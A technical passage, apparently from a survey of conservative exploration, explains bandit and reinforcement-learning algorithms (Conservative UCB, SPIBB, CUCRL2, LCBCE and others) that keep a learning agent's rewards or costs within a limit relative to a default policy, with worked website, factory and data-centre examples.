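To see where the first term comes from, suppose every new page is worse than the default by a small amount $\Delta$, except that one of them might be better by $\Delta$. Telling these cases apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ trials of each page. If all the pages are worse, each trial loses $\Delta$, for a total of about $K/\Delta$. The company can lose only $\alpha\mu_0T$ in total, so it cannot run all these trials if $\Delta$ is below roughly $K/(\alpha\mu_0T)$. It may then miss a page that would have earned $\Delta$ more in every round, a loss of about $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ over $T$ rounds.

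This lower bound applies even if the company only has to meet its limit in the final round. In the worst case, meeting the limit in every round therefore costs the company no more revenue than meeting it only at the end, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

### As the allowance shrinks

Conservative UCB first tries an alternative page in round $1/\alpha$, whatever the default page earns, and the regret added by the constraint grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. The table shows the effect for a default page that earns 0.5 on average.

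| Allowance | Saved per default round | First trial | Price of the constraint, relative to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | Round 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.005 | Round 100 | 10 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | Round 1,000 | 100 times |
| 0.01% | 0.00005 | Round 10,000 | 1,000 times |

In an experiment of 10,000 rounds, an allowance of 0.01% permits a total loss of half a unit and leaves time for one trial, in the last round. This is the constant limit that Lattimore showed to be so costly, and with no allowance at all the company would never try anything. (The prices in the last column come from the bound. The actual loss can't exceed what the company would lose by always showing the default.)

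A small allowance matters less when the default page is close to the best and most alternatives are clearly worse. UCB drops the bad pages quickly, and the extra rounds on the default lose little revenue because the default is good. Wu and colleagues consider this case more informative than the worst case, and it fits a company whose engineers have spent years improving the default page.

### Too many default rounds

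Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms in simulations with a default page averaging 0.5, one better alternative at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With a 10% allowance, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB, but it did much worse when the allowance was close to zero. An algorithm by Lattimore that had to meet the limit only in the last round did better than Conservative UCB because it could explore early. The lower bound doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores constant factors.

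At 10%, the constraint should hardly have mattered in this test. Showing all five pages equally often would average 0.46, above the limit of 0.45. A trial of one of the worse pages actually uses only 0.05 of the budget, but Conservative UCB counts it as using 0.45 until it has enough evidence. Even with the narrower of Wu and colleagues' two kinds of range, the best page needs about 50 trials before its lower end rises above 0. If every estimate equalled the true average, the algorithm would show the default about 3,400 times in 10,000 rounds, when a handful of times would have been enough.

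Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found the same problem by giving Conservative UCB the true averages for its budget check. Its regret was then almost the same as that of ordinary UCB, so most of its extra regret had come from underestimating the budget.

They made two changes. First, their algorithm adds up the rewards the company has received from its trials and subtracts a single margin for luck, instead of making a separate pessimistic estimate for every page. Good and bad luck partly cancel out in a total, so one margin can be much smaller than the sum of many. Second, when the company can't afford UCB's first choice, the algorithm shows the most promising page it can afford, and uses the default only if there is none. Such a page may build up the budget while providing information.

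Garcelon and colleagues tested these changes on 70 sets of ten pages, with a 5% allowance, a million rounds and the fourth-best page as the default. In the set where the new algorithm had the smallest advantage, the single margin reduced regret by 43%, the new way of choosing pages by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. In a test based on real ratings of 40 jokes, with a 1% allowance, a version of the algorithm had less than half the regret of its predecessor. Conservative UCB already comes close to the lower bound, so they could not prove a better worst-case bound. The evidence for their changes therefore comes from these experiments.

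If the company is also unsure what its default page earns, Conservative UCB assumes the upper end of the plausible range, both when crediting rounds that showed the default and when setting the amount the company has to match. This barely affects the regret bound, and it made little difference in Wu and colleagues' simulations. Cheng (2026) points out in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* that an algorithm can also be too cautious when the old and new pages share a layout whose appeal is uncertain. An error about the layout shifts both estimates in the same direction, so it largely cancels out in the difference between the pages. An algorithm that assumes the worst about the new page and the best about the old one counts that error twice. Cheng's algorithm bounds the difference directly, and in experiments it returned to the default much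 less often.

### How often ordinary learners break the limit

In Garcelon and colleagues' tests, ordinary UCB fell well below the limit early on, while the algorithms that checked the limit in every round never did. The page averages lay between 0.25 and 0.75, so trying all ten pages equally often would average about 0.50. The fourth-best page would average about 0.57, which puts the limit at 0.54. UCB therefore starts about 0.04 a round below the limit. It eventually makes up the shortfall and ends with a larger surplus than the cautious algorithms because it finds the best page sooner.

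*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) reports how often this happens in a related problem, where the agent offers two items at a time and learns only which one the user prefers. Of two ordinary learners, MaxInP broke the limit in every setting except the loosest, and BT-IGW broke it in every setting. The conservative versions never broke it. In the main test of 10,000 rounds, the conservative version of MaxInP never fell below 99.1% of the default's total. Its regret was 1.39 times that of ordinary MaxInP, and always choosing the default had 3.5 times the regret of the conservative version. But these totals count only the better item in each pair, so an agent could offer a very poor item alongside a good one without using any budget.

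Some companies can tolerate an early shortfall if they recover in time. Garcelon and colleagues adapted their algorithm for a manager who checks the total only at regular intervals. The algorithm counts in advance the surplus that the default would build up before the next check. With a 10% allowance and a check every 1,000 rounds, the company could use all of the first 100 rounds for trials. Even if these earned nothing, playing the default for the remaining 900 rounds at 0.5 units each would earn 450 units, exactly 90% of the 500 it would have earned over all 1,000. If the checks are far enough apart, the constraint no longer adds anything to the regret bound, but Zonlex could run out of cash before the first check.

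### Promises about actual revenue

A company that has to repay a debt needs actual revenue, so a guarantee about average revenue may be of little use to it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) requires the revenue actually received to stay above the limit after every visitor, with certainty. Its method, GenCB, can be added to any standard bandit algorithm. Before trying an alternative page, GenCB adds up all the revenue so far and checks that the company would still be within its limit if the next visitor brought in nothing. If not, it shows the default page.

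This promise is stricter than Wu and colagues', but it often costs less to keep because the company knows its past revenue exactly and needs no margin for uncertainty. In the example, the first trial still comes in round 10. If each click brings in 1 unit, a click on that trial raises the budget from 0.45 to 1. That is enough for two more trials immediately, even if neither brings in anything, whereas Conservative UCB would require nine more default rounds before its next trial.

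Du and colleagues can safely use the surplus from lucky clicks because they guarantee a realised total and assume that the default always gives the same known reward. Returning to the default therefore never reduces the budget. The similar rule "risk what you've won" was unsafe in rock-paper-scissors because the guarantee there concerned average winnings and the random default could lose a round. A constant reward is a better assumption for a bank deposit than for a web page, where the number of clicks varies. Du and colleagues write that a known range for the default's reward would also be enough, with a small change to the check.

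Wu and colleagues had already used the same check for alternatives whose rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, and it kept actual revenue within the limit there too. For that harder problem, their bound on the added loss from the constraint grows with $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, which is 400 in the example, instead of 20. They could not determine whether the problem is that much harder or whether a better algorithm or proof would lower the bound.

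Du and colleagues show that the check works well when the averages are fixed. They prove that the extra regret then stays below a constant however long the experiment lasts, while Wu and colleagues' bound grows logarithmically. In simulations with 24 to 144 alternatives, GenCB had much lower regret than Conservative UCB because it showed the default less often.

### A limit in every round

All these companies can save unused allowance for later, but a doctor can't justify harming one patient by citing good results with earlier ones. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) therefore applies the limit to each round separately, so a surplus from one round cannot offset a loss in another. The expected reward must stay above a fixed threshold in every round, with high probability.

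An agent that had to choose between the default and a completely unknown option could never try the unknown one under this rule. Khezeli and Bitar avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can blend options, as a doctor might adjust the mixture of several treatments. Rewards are linear, meaning that an option's average reward is a weighted sum of its measurable features, with unknown weights, so blending a little of a random option into the default changes the reward only slightly. In their simulation, the default earned 2.24 and the threshold was 80% of that. The agent could safely give the random option a weight of up to 22.4%.

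A website can achieve a similar blend by showing a new page to some of its visitors. If the page might earn nothing and the company can lose at most 10% in each round, it can show the page to a tenth of its visitors, as in a typical A/B test. Conservative UCB starts at the same rate, with one trial in every ten rounds. Once the company finds a good page, Conservative UCB lets it use the surplus from that page to fund trials of others. With a limit in every round, each new page must start at a tenth of visitors again, and the company can increase that share only as evidence about the page itself improves. If it becomes confident that the page earns at least 0.3, for example, it can show the page to a quarter of its visitors.

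Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm starts with small departures from the default and makes larger ones as it becomes more certain which options are safe. Its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log T$. In 250 simulated runs, a linear version of Conservative UCB broke the per-round limit early on, as its rules allow, while the new algorithm never did. The new algorithm had higher regret at first, but the gap grew more slowly as it learned. An agent that stays within a percentage limit in every round also stays within that limit on its total, so the per-round guarantee is strictly stronger.

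Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, apply per-round limits to many related tasks at once, each with its own default and limit. The agent begins by blending random options into the defaults, uses the results from all the tasks to learn what they have in common, and then chooses the option that looks best in each. In tests on simulated data, two methods without this constraint had lower regret but broke the limits many times, while Lin and Moothedath's method never did. A method that kept to the limits but learned each task separately had higher regret than theirs. The proof assumes that the features of the chosen options are random in every phase, which Lin and Moothedath acknowledge is restrictive once the agent starts choosing options deliberately.

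The limit can also apply to a group instead of each member. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), a network of agents chooses one action together, and their average expected reward must stay above the limit in every round. One agent can therefore do very badly if the others do well enough to compensate.

### When the default cannot refill the budget

Conservative UCB can always rebuild its budget by returning to the old page. Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, study experiments in which this is impossible. The agent knows the default's average reward but can only try the alternatives, and it aims to identify the best one within a fixed number of trials. It starts with a stake $B$, and its total rewards may never fall more than $B$ below what the default would have earned on average.

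Each trial changes the budget by the reward minus the default's average. If the default averages 0.5, a click adds 0.5 and no click subtracts 0.5. In the long run, an alternative that averages 0.6 adds 0.1 per trial, while one that averages 0.4 subtracts 0.1. Only alternatives better than the default reliably refill the budget, and the agent doesn't yet know which ones they are.

In each phase, SHPRR (Sequential Halving with Proportional Regret Rationing) tries all the remaining alternatives in turn, then keeps the half with the best results. Each phase has its own share of the budget and passes anything left over to the next. A trial can use at most one unit of budget, so the agent starts one only if the phase has at least one unit left. The total loss therefore never exceeds $B$.

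Each trial uses more of the budget on average in early phases, because more bad alternatives remain. SHPRR therefore gives these phases a larger share, in proportion to the number of remaining alternatives raised to a power between 0 and 1. If there are eight alternatives at the start, the three phases test eight, four and two of them. A power of 0 gives each phase a third of the budget, a power of 0.5 gives them about 45%, 32% and 23%, and a power of 1 gives them 57%, 29% and 14%. Spending too little at first lets bad alternatives survive into later phases, where they use up more budget, but spending too much leaves little for the close comparison at the end.

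Nouli and colleagues ran each test 500 times. In one simulated problem, SHPRR with a power of 0.9 found the best alternative in 93% of runs, compared with 52.8% for an earlier method that divides the budget equally. Two other methods, which the researchers modified to stop when the budget ran out, found it in 46.2% and 3.4% of runs. The equal-division method is the fairest comparison because the other two were not designed for a limited budget. In a simpler problem with one outstanding alternative, one of the modified methods succeeded in 99.8% of runs, compared with 89% to 91% for SHPRR.

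They also used votes from three *New Yorker* cartoon caption contests, with thousands of captions each, and data on online advertising campaigns. A power of 0.5 gave the highest success rate in three of these four tests, including 72% in one caption contest and 71.6% for the advertisements. The success rate fell in two of the contests when the early phases got an even larger share. A power of 0.5 is a reasonable choice for a company that knows little about its alternatives, although the best value depends on how quickly bad alternatives drop out.

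## Reinforcement learning that must keep up with an existing policy

Conservative UCB can always rebuild its budget by returning to the old page, but in reinforcement learning a departure can also reduce what the default earns afterwards. The simplest way to avoid having to account for this is to risk no loss, by changing the default only when the agent has evidence that the new policy will be at least as good. Researchers call this goal safe policy improvement.

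### Mixing in a better policy

An agent can improve a policy by estimating the long-run value of every action and then switching to the best-looking action in every state. This works if the estimates are exact. If they are only approximate, the new policy may choose badly in some states and end up in others where it chooses even worse. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more cautious update called conservative policy iteration. In every state, the agent follows the new policy $\pi'$ with a small probability $m$ and the current policy $\pi$ otherwise:

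$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-m)\,\pi + m\,\pi'.$$

The size of $m$ depends on the new policy's estimated advantage. The advantage of an action is how much more the agent would earn by taking it once and then returning to the current policy than by following the current policy throughout. The policy advantage $\mathbb{A}$ is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the current policy visits.

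Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, performance depends mainly on the next ten steps or so. If performance is the discounted average reward per step, Kakade and Langford prove that the update changes it by at least

$$\frac{m}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2m\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-m)}\right),$$

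where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the new policy's largest average advantage or disadvantage in any one state.

The first time the agent follows the new policy, it is still in a state that the current policy would have reached, so on average it gains $\mathbb{A}$. After that it may be in unfamiliar states, where the new policy could do harm. The gain is proportional to $m$. The harm requires at least two uses of the new policy, so for small $m$ it is proportional to $m^2$. A small enough $m$ therefore guarantees an improvement whenever $\mathbb{A}$ is positive. Kakade and Langford choose

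$$m = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{4},$$

which improves performance by at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\mathbb{A}$ is 0.1, the agent follows the new policy only 0.25% of the time, and its performance rises by at least 0.00125.

The agent has to estimate $\mathbb{A}$ from trajectories, each a record of the states, actions and rewards in one run. With four actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, Kakade and Langford's proof requires more than 700,000 trajectories before each update. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) found the method impractical even for a grid of 16 squares, because a single update needed more trajectories than the 1,400 in their experiment.

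Each trajectory also includes an action chosen at random, and the guarantee doesn't cover any reward lost to that action. This is harmless in a simulator but could be expensive in a real warehouse. The guarantee also applies only to starting states the researcher chooses, usually a wide range so that the agent learns about rare situations. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that performance from the real starting states may not improve with every update.

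Popular algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) also limit the size of each update. In *Reliable Critics*, Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) argue that the guarantees for cautious updates require accurate value estimates for every state and action, which are unrealistic in large problems. This overstates the requirement in Kakade and Langford's theorem, which needs accuracy only on average over the states visited. Eshwar and colleagues' method maintains a lower bound on the policy's value that never decreases from one update to the next. The policy's value can still fall, though not below the bound, so the method protects the default's performance only if the bound starts close to it.

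*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) proves that an agent can improve steadily while learning a model of its environment, provided each update stays close to the current policy. Its algorithm did at least as well as PPO on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

### Testing a replacement on old data

A company that has used one policy for years may have enough records to judge another without trying it. Thomas and colleagues do this with importance sampling, which gives more weight to trajectories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If a trajectory under the default $\pi_b$ earned a total of $G$, its contribution to the estimate for the new policy $\pi$ is

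$$G \times \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)}{\pi_b(a_1 \mid s_1)} \times \dots \times \frac{\pi(a_T \mid s_T)}{\pi_b(a_T \mid s_T)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The average of these contributions is correct in expectation, but it can be very noisy. Suppose the default took each of ten actions with probability 0.5 and the new policy would take them with probability 0.9. That one trajectory then has a weight of about 357.

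Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the trajectories to choose a candidate policy and the rest to test it. They accept the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its performance is at least the required level, usually the default's estimated performance. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the company keeps its default. The separate test data matter because an algorithm that tested many candidates on the same data would probably find one that passed by luck.

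In Mountain Car, a standard test where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strictest version of the method found an improvement with 900 trajectories. Keeping the candidate close to the default reduced this to 400. A less strict statistical test needed as few as 50, but its error rate can exceed the chosen limit. In practice, Thomas and colleagues wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, compared with the 5% they allowed.

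The method can also run repeatedly, collecting new data with each accepted policy. The original paper bounded the chance of ever accepting a bad policy at twice the error rate of one test. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to the error rate multiplied by the number of tests. With a 5% error rate, the bound reaches 100% after 20 tests, so a company that plans many updates needs a much lower error rate for each test.

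### Copying the default where data are thin

Thomas and colleagues accept or reject a policy as a whole. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that decides action by action where the agent may depart from its default. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the agent keeps the default's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data.

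For example, suppose the default in some state goes left 50% of the time, right 30%, up 15% and down 5%. If the data contain too few moves up or down, the agent keeps those at 15% and 5%. It then puts the other 80% on left or right, whichever looks better.

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares where moves often went in the wrong direction. The default scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. For each setting, they did 100,000 runs, generating a new dataset and training a policy on it each time. They then measured the average score across all runs and across the worst 1%.

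Ordinary learning from the same data improved on the default on average, but its worst policies were disastrous, sometimes even with large datasets. The default took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, so a lucky result could make a bad action look excellent. SPIBB's worst runs almost always did better than the default, except for slight losses with a low threshold and only ten trajectories. A method that optimized for the worst plausible environment did badly because its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and never went to the goal.

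SPIBB was most useful when the default was already good. In randomly generated problems with 50 states, ordinary learning easily beat a poor default, and SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. When the default was very good, only SPIBB stayed acceptably close to the default in its worst 1% of runs. In a helicopter simulation, a neural network trained in the ordinary way did worse than the default on average. A version of SPIBB did better than the default on average and, with a threshold of at least 8, also in the worst 10% of runs.

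The theorem behind SPIBB gives much weaker assurance than these results. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, a largest possible return of $V$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, the new policy's loss relative to the default is at most

$$\frac{4V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

minus the improvement estimated from the data. In the 25-square grid, with $\gamma = 0.95$, a threshold of 20 and 95% confidence, the expression comes to about 128, although no policy can earn more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds therefore comes from the experiments.

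The data requirement is still a concern in recent work. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a guarantee covering every state and action needs substantial data, and presents SPIBB as the practical alternative. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains how to use a binary search to find the threshold for a chosen guarantee.

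All these methods require evidence of a gain in advance, and none of them uses past gains to offset the risk of trying something uncertain. Even if a new policy has earned the company a million more than the default, SPIBB is no more likely to try an action that appears only twice in the data. The agent may therefore never discover that a rare action is excellent.

### When an action changes what the default can earn

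*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) lets the agent use its accumulated surplus to depart from the default. As in Conservative UCB, the agent must always keep its total reward above $1-\alpha$ times the default's total, where $\alpha$ is the fraction it is allowed to lose. But the bandit tally counts only immediate rewards, so it can miss most of the reward lost by a departure.

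Suppose a factory's default way of running its machines earns 10 a day and the owner accepts 9. A faster way earns 12 on the first day but breaks a machine, and the default then earns only 2 a day for the five days until the machine is repaired. Bandit accounting would add 3 to the budget for the fast day. Over the next five days, however, the factory earns 7 a day less than the owner's minimum, so the budget ends up 32 lower than before the fast day. Returning to the default reduces the budget until the repair and then adds only 1 a day, so the factory needs another 32 days to recover the loss.

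Garcelon and colleagues considered several ways to define the limit. Comparing each policy's long-run average reward with the default's would ignore temporary losses like those during the repair. A limit on actual rewards would be impossible to guarantee, because even the best policy can get low rewards by chance. The expected total over every possible course of learning would be a sensible measure, but the agent experiences only one course and can't estimate the others accurately.

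After every step, the sequence of policies the agent has actually used must have an average reward, if run from the original starting state, of at least $1-\alpha$ times what the default would have earned on average from the same state. The agent must meet this requirement at every step with high probability.

### Checking a whole policy before running it

The CUCRL2 algorithm builds on UCRL2, a standard learner that estimates a range for each reward and each probability of moving between states. UCRL2 chooses the policy that would be best if the true values were the most favourable ones in those ranges. It runs that policy for an episode, which ends when the agent has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. CUCRL2 also ends an episode once it is one step longer than the previous one, so the agent knows in advance how long a new policy could run.

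Before each episode, CUCRL2 re-evaluates UCRL2's proposed policy using the least favourable values. This gives a pessimistic long-run average $g$ and a margin $s$ for the effect of the starting state. Over $T$ steps, the policy's expected total is at least $Tg - s$. In the factory, the default has a long-run average of 10 and a margin of 40, because a broken machine lowers the total by 8 a day for five days.

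Let $g_b$ and $s_b$ be the default's known average and margin, and let $g_j$, $s_j$ and $T_j$ be the average, margin and length for episode $j$. If the next episode $k$ can last at most $T_k$ steps, the agent may run the new policy when

$$\sum_{j<k}\Big[T_j\big(g_j-(1-\alpha)g_b\big)-s_j\Big] - (1-\alpha)s_b + T_k\min\big\{0,\ g_k-(1-\alpha)g_b\big\} - s_k \ \ge\ 0.$$

This leaves out small corrections for numerical error. The sum is the surplus from past episodes, and the last two terms are the most the new policy could lose. Even if the new policy looks better than the limit, the agent doesn't count the expected gain, because the episode might end almost immediately. When the test fails, the agent runs the default for the whole episode.

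The default refills the budget slowly in these accounts because of the margins. With a 10% allowance, a default episode in the factory adds 1 a day but subtracts 40 for the unknown starting state, so an episode shorter than 40 days reduces the budget. CUCRL2 still uses the data from these episodes to improve its model.

Garcelon and colleagues prove that CUCRL2, like UCRL2, has regret to the best policy of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors. The constraint therefore doesn't change how quickly the average loss per step shrinks. It is still a greater burden here than in the bandit problem, because their bound on the number of default steps also grows like $\sqrt{T}$, while the number of default rounds in the bandit problem grows only logarithmically.

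The proof assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy, which rules out permanent damage. The regret bound also depends on how long getting from one state to another could take under the worst policy, because CUCRL2 has to make pessimistic estimates for the policies it has used. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this dependence.

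### Ordering stock for a warehouse

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a stock-control problem. Each month, a manager orders items for a warehouse that holds up to six, without knowing what demand will be. The default ordering rule earned an average of 0.565 per step, compared with 0.603 for the best rule. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 70,000 steps each.

CUCRL2 followed the default at first, then alternated between the default and new policies, and eventually behaved like UCRL2. A smaller allowance made the first stage longer. UCRL2 learned faster because it could try very poor policies early on. CUCRL2 never broke the limit, but UCRL2 often did during the first 15,000 steps, especially when the allowance was small.

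The results are more encouraging than the theorem. With a 10% allowance, the bound permits more than 30 million default steps in this problem, so it is uninformative for a run of 70,000 steps. The tested version of CUCRL2 also re-evaluated its past policies whenever its model improved, which gave it a better estimate of its budget. Garcelon and colleagues note that their regret proof does not cover this change.

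### Making an ordinary learner conservative

Tracking the surplus is much simpler if every episode has a fixed length and begins in the same state, like a computer game that restarts after each attempt. Damage then lasts only until the next episode, and the default has the same expected total reward in every episode. The surplus can be tracked as in the bandit case, with a whole policy in place of a single web page. Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm for this setting needs only a logarithmic number of default episodes.

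Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, show how to add the constraint to almost any learner in this setting. They improve on BudgetFirst, an algorithm that accumulates enough surplus to cover all the learner's possible losses before it starts to experiment, which is more than it needs. A learner loses most at the beginning. Later it does better than the constraint requires and recovers those losses, so the agent needs only enough surplus to cover the largest cumulative shortfall.

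Suppose the learner's regret to the best policy is at most $C\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ episodes. Let $V_0$ be the default's average earnings per episode and $\Delta_0$ the amount by which the best policy exceeds them. The limit is $\alpha V_0 + \Delta_0$ below the best policy in each episode, so the learner's total can fall below the limit by at most

$$C\sqrt{t} - (\alpha V_0 + \Delta_0)\,t.$$

This is largest when $\sqrt{t} = C/\big(2(\alpha V_0+\Delta_0)\big)$, where it equals

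$$B = \frac{C^2}{4(\alpha V_0+\Delta_0)}.$$

Each episode under the default policy adds $\alpha V_0$ to the surplus, so the agent needs $B/(\alpha V_0)$ default episodes before it switches to the learner, however long the experiment lasts.

In the website example, the default page averages 0.5, the best page averages 0.6 and the allowance is 10%. If the learner's regret is at most $3\sqrt{t}$, it can reach 300 after 10,000 visitors, and BudgetFirst would show the default page 6,000 times to cover it. But the learner is never more than 15 units below the limit, a shortfall it can reach after 100 visitors. The company can build up a 15-unit surplus by showing the default page 300 times, which costs it 30 units in missed revenue instead of 600.

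This calculation requires the company to know that the best page is 0.1 better than the default. A company that doesn't know this can safely assume there is no difference, but it must then save 45 units and show the old page 900 times. Yang and colleagues' second algorithm, LCBCE, removes the need to know $\Delta_0$ by alternating between the default and the learner, as Conservative UCB does.

In each episode, the learner proposes a policy and provides lower confidence bounds for it and every policy it has already run. LCBCE adds up these bounds and calculates how far below the limit the learner could be after the next episode. If the default episodes so far have saved at least that much, the agent runs the proposed policy. Otherwise, it runs the default. The learner receives data only from episodes in which the agent follows its proposals, so its regret guarantee still holds for those episodes.

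The total regret is at most of order

$$C\sqrt{T} + \frac{C^2\Delta_0}{\alpha V_0(\alpha V_0+\Delta_0)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, provided the learner's confidence bounds also become accurate quickly enough. The second term is the price of the constraint. It disappears when the default is already optimal, because running it then costs nothing.

Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for every conservative algorithm. An algorithm that rarely runs the default can't accumulate enough surplus to cover the losses that learning requires, and one that runs it often gives up $\Delta_0$ each time. So when the ordinary learner is optimal, its conservative version is nearly optimal. In problems with $S$ states and $H$ steps per episode, the loss that the constraint adds in their bound is smaller than in Garcelon and colleagues' by a factor of $SH^2$, which is 700 for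 seven states and ten steps.

The reduction doesn't help the factory owner whose machine stays broken. It requires every episode to start fresh, so that the default always earns $V_0$ and adds a known amount to the budget.

### Learning about one policy from another's results

LCBCE needs a learner that can calculate lower bounds for its policies. When the number of states is limited, the learner can get these bounds from a model of the environment. A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so engineers often choose a family of policies with a few adjustable parameters and search for the best settings.

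*Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (Azize and Gaizi, 2021) treats each policy setting as an arm in a bandit problem. Similar settings produce similar behaviour, so the results of one policy help to evaluate others. The agent combines the trajectories from all its past policies by importance sampling and caps very large weights to reduce noise. It then uses the resulting confidence bounds to choose between a new policy and the default, as Conservative UCB does with web pages.

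The regret is provably of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, if the policies are similar enough to keep the importance weights from becoming too large. But the search time is exponential in the number of parameters, so the method with this guarantee is practical only for small families of policies.

Azize and Gaizi used the same stock-control problem as Garcelon and colleagues, with 10,000 steps, a 10% allowance and 20 runs. Without the constraint, their learner did worse than the default and did not catch up. The best ordering rule waits until stock falls to a certain level and then refills the warehouse, but the learner could choose only policies in which orders depended linearly on stock. The conservative version of the learner had about the same regret as the default.

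The constraint thus prevented most of the damage from a badly chosen learner, but it couldn't make the learner find a better policy. CUCRL2, which had no such restriction on its policies, learned only slightly more slowly than UCRL2 in the same test. The proof for Azize and Gaizi's method also assumes that the default belongs to the family of policies, which was probably untrue here because the default was a refill rule. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) extends the approach with another guaranteed algorithm, which uses importance sampling, and with a general framework for neural networks.

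These rules for conservative exploration limit only the running total, so a learner with a large surplus can still have a terrible episode. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) therefore applies the limit to each episode separately, and *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies it to every step within an episode.

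## Keeping costs within limits at every step of a task

Conservative exploration keeps an agent's expected rewards close to the default's, with high probability. That guarantee is too weak for a data centre's cooling system, where one bad hour can overheat the servers. In *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a limit that must hold with certainty at every step of every episode, including the first few, when the agent has learned almost nothing.

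The agent receives a reward and a cost at each step. The default might be hand-written cooling rules that keep a data center's servers safe but waste electricity. The agent departs from the default to earn more reward, such as energy savings, and the budget limits the extra cost, such as heat.

Let $J_h$ be the agent's accumulated cost after $h$ steps, and $J_h^\dagger$ the cost the default would have accumulated in the same circumstances. The limit at every step is

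$$J_h \le (1+\lambda)\,J_h^\dagger + hb.$$

The allowance for each step is a fixed amount $b$ plus a fraction $\lambda$ of the default's cost. If the default costs 10 an hour, $b$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the allowance is 2 an hour. The agent's total cost may then be at most 12 after one hour, 24 after two and 36 after three.

Garcelon and colleagues rejected a limit on actual rewards because bad luck can give any policy poor results. Yang, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the agent's policy with the default under the same luck. A heatwave that raises the agent's costs would also have raised the default's, so the limit rises as well.

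Most other work on limiting costs in reinforcement learning limits only the expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this does not guarantee that every individual run stays within the limit. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "anytime" in a weaker sense, requiring the policy to meet a limit on expected cost after every training update, though a single run may still exceed it.

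### Paying for the way back

Suppose the agent turns the cooling down by one notch for an hour and then returns to the default. The room warms up slowly, so the departure adds 2 to the cost in the first hour, 3 in the second and 2 in the third.

| Hour | Action | Cost | Total cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooling down one notch | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Default | 13 | 25 | 24 |
| 3 | Default | 12 | 37 | 36 |

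The departure's immediate cost equals the allowance, so the agent stays within the limit in the first hour. It exceeds the limit an hour later, even though it returned to the default right away. Before departing, the agent therefore has to reserve part of its budget for the extra costs on the way back.

The agent also can't observe $J_h^\dagger$, because it never sees the room as the default would have left it. Yang, Li and colleagues solve both problems by measuring how far each action is from the one the default would take in the current state, and bounding the damage a departure of that size can do.

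### How far the agent may depart

Let $k_0$ be the most that one unit of departure can add to the cost immediately, and $k_n$ the most it can add $n$ steps later if the agent returns to the default. In an episode of $H$ steps, the largest total cost of one unit of departure at step $h$ is

$$\Gamma_h = k_0 + k_1 + \dots + k_{H-h}.$$

If $d_h$ is the size of the departure and $D_h$ the budget, the agent must choose an action with

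$$\Gamma_h\, d_h \le D_h.$$

The first budget is $D_1 = \lambda\varepsilon + b$, where $\varepsilon$ is the lowest cost any step can have. After that,

$$D_h = \max\{D_{h-1} - \Gamma_{h-1}d_{h-1},\; R_{h-1}\} + \lambda\varepsilon + b.$$

The first option in the brackets subtracts the whole possible cost of the last departure. The second, $R_{h-1}$, uses the costs the agent has actually seen:

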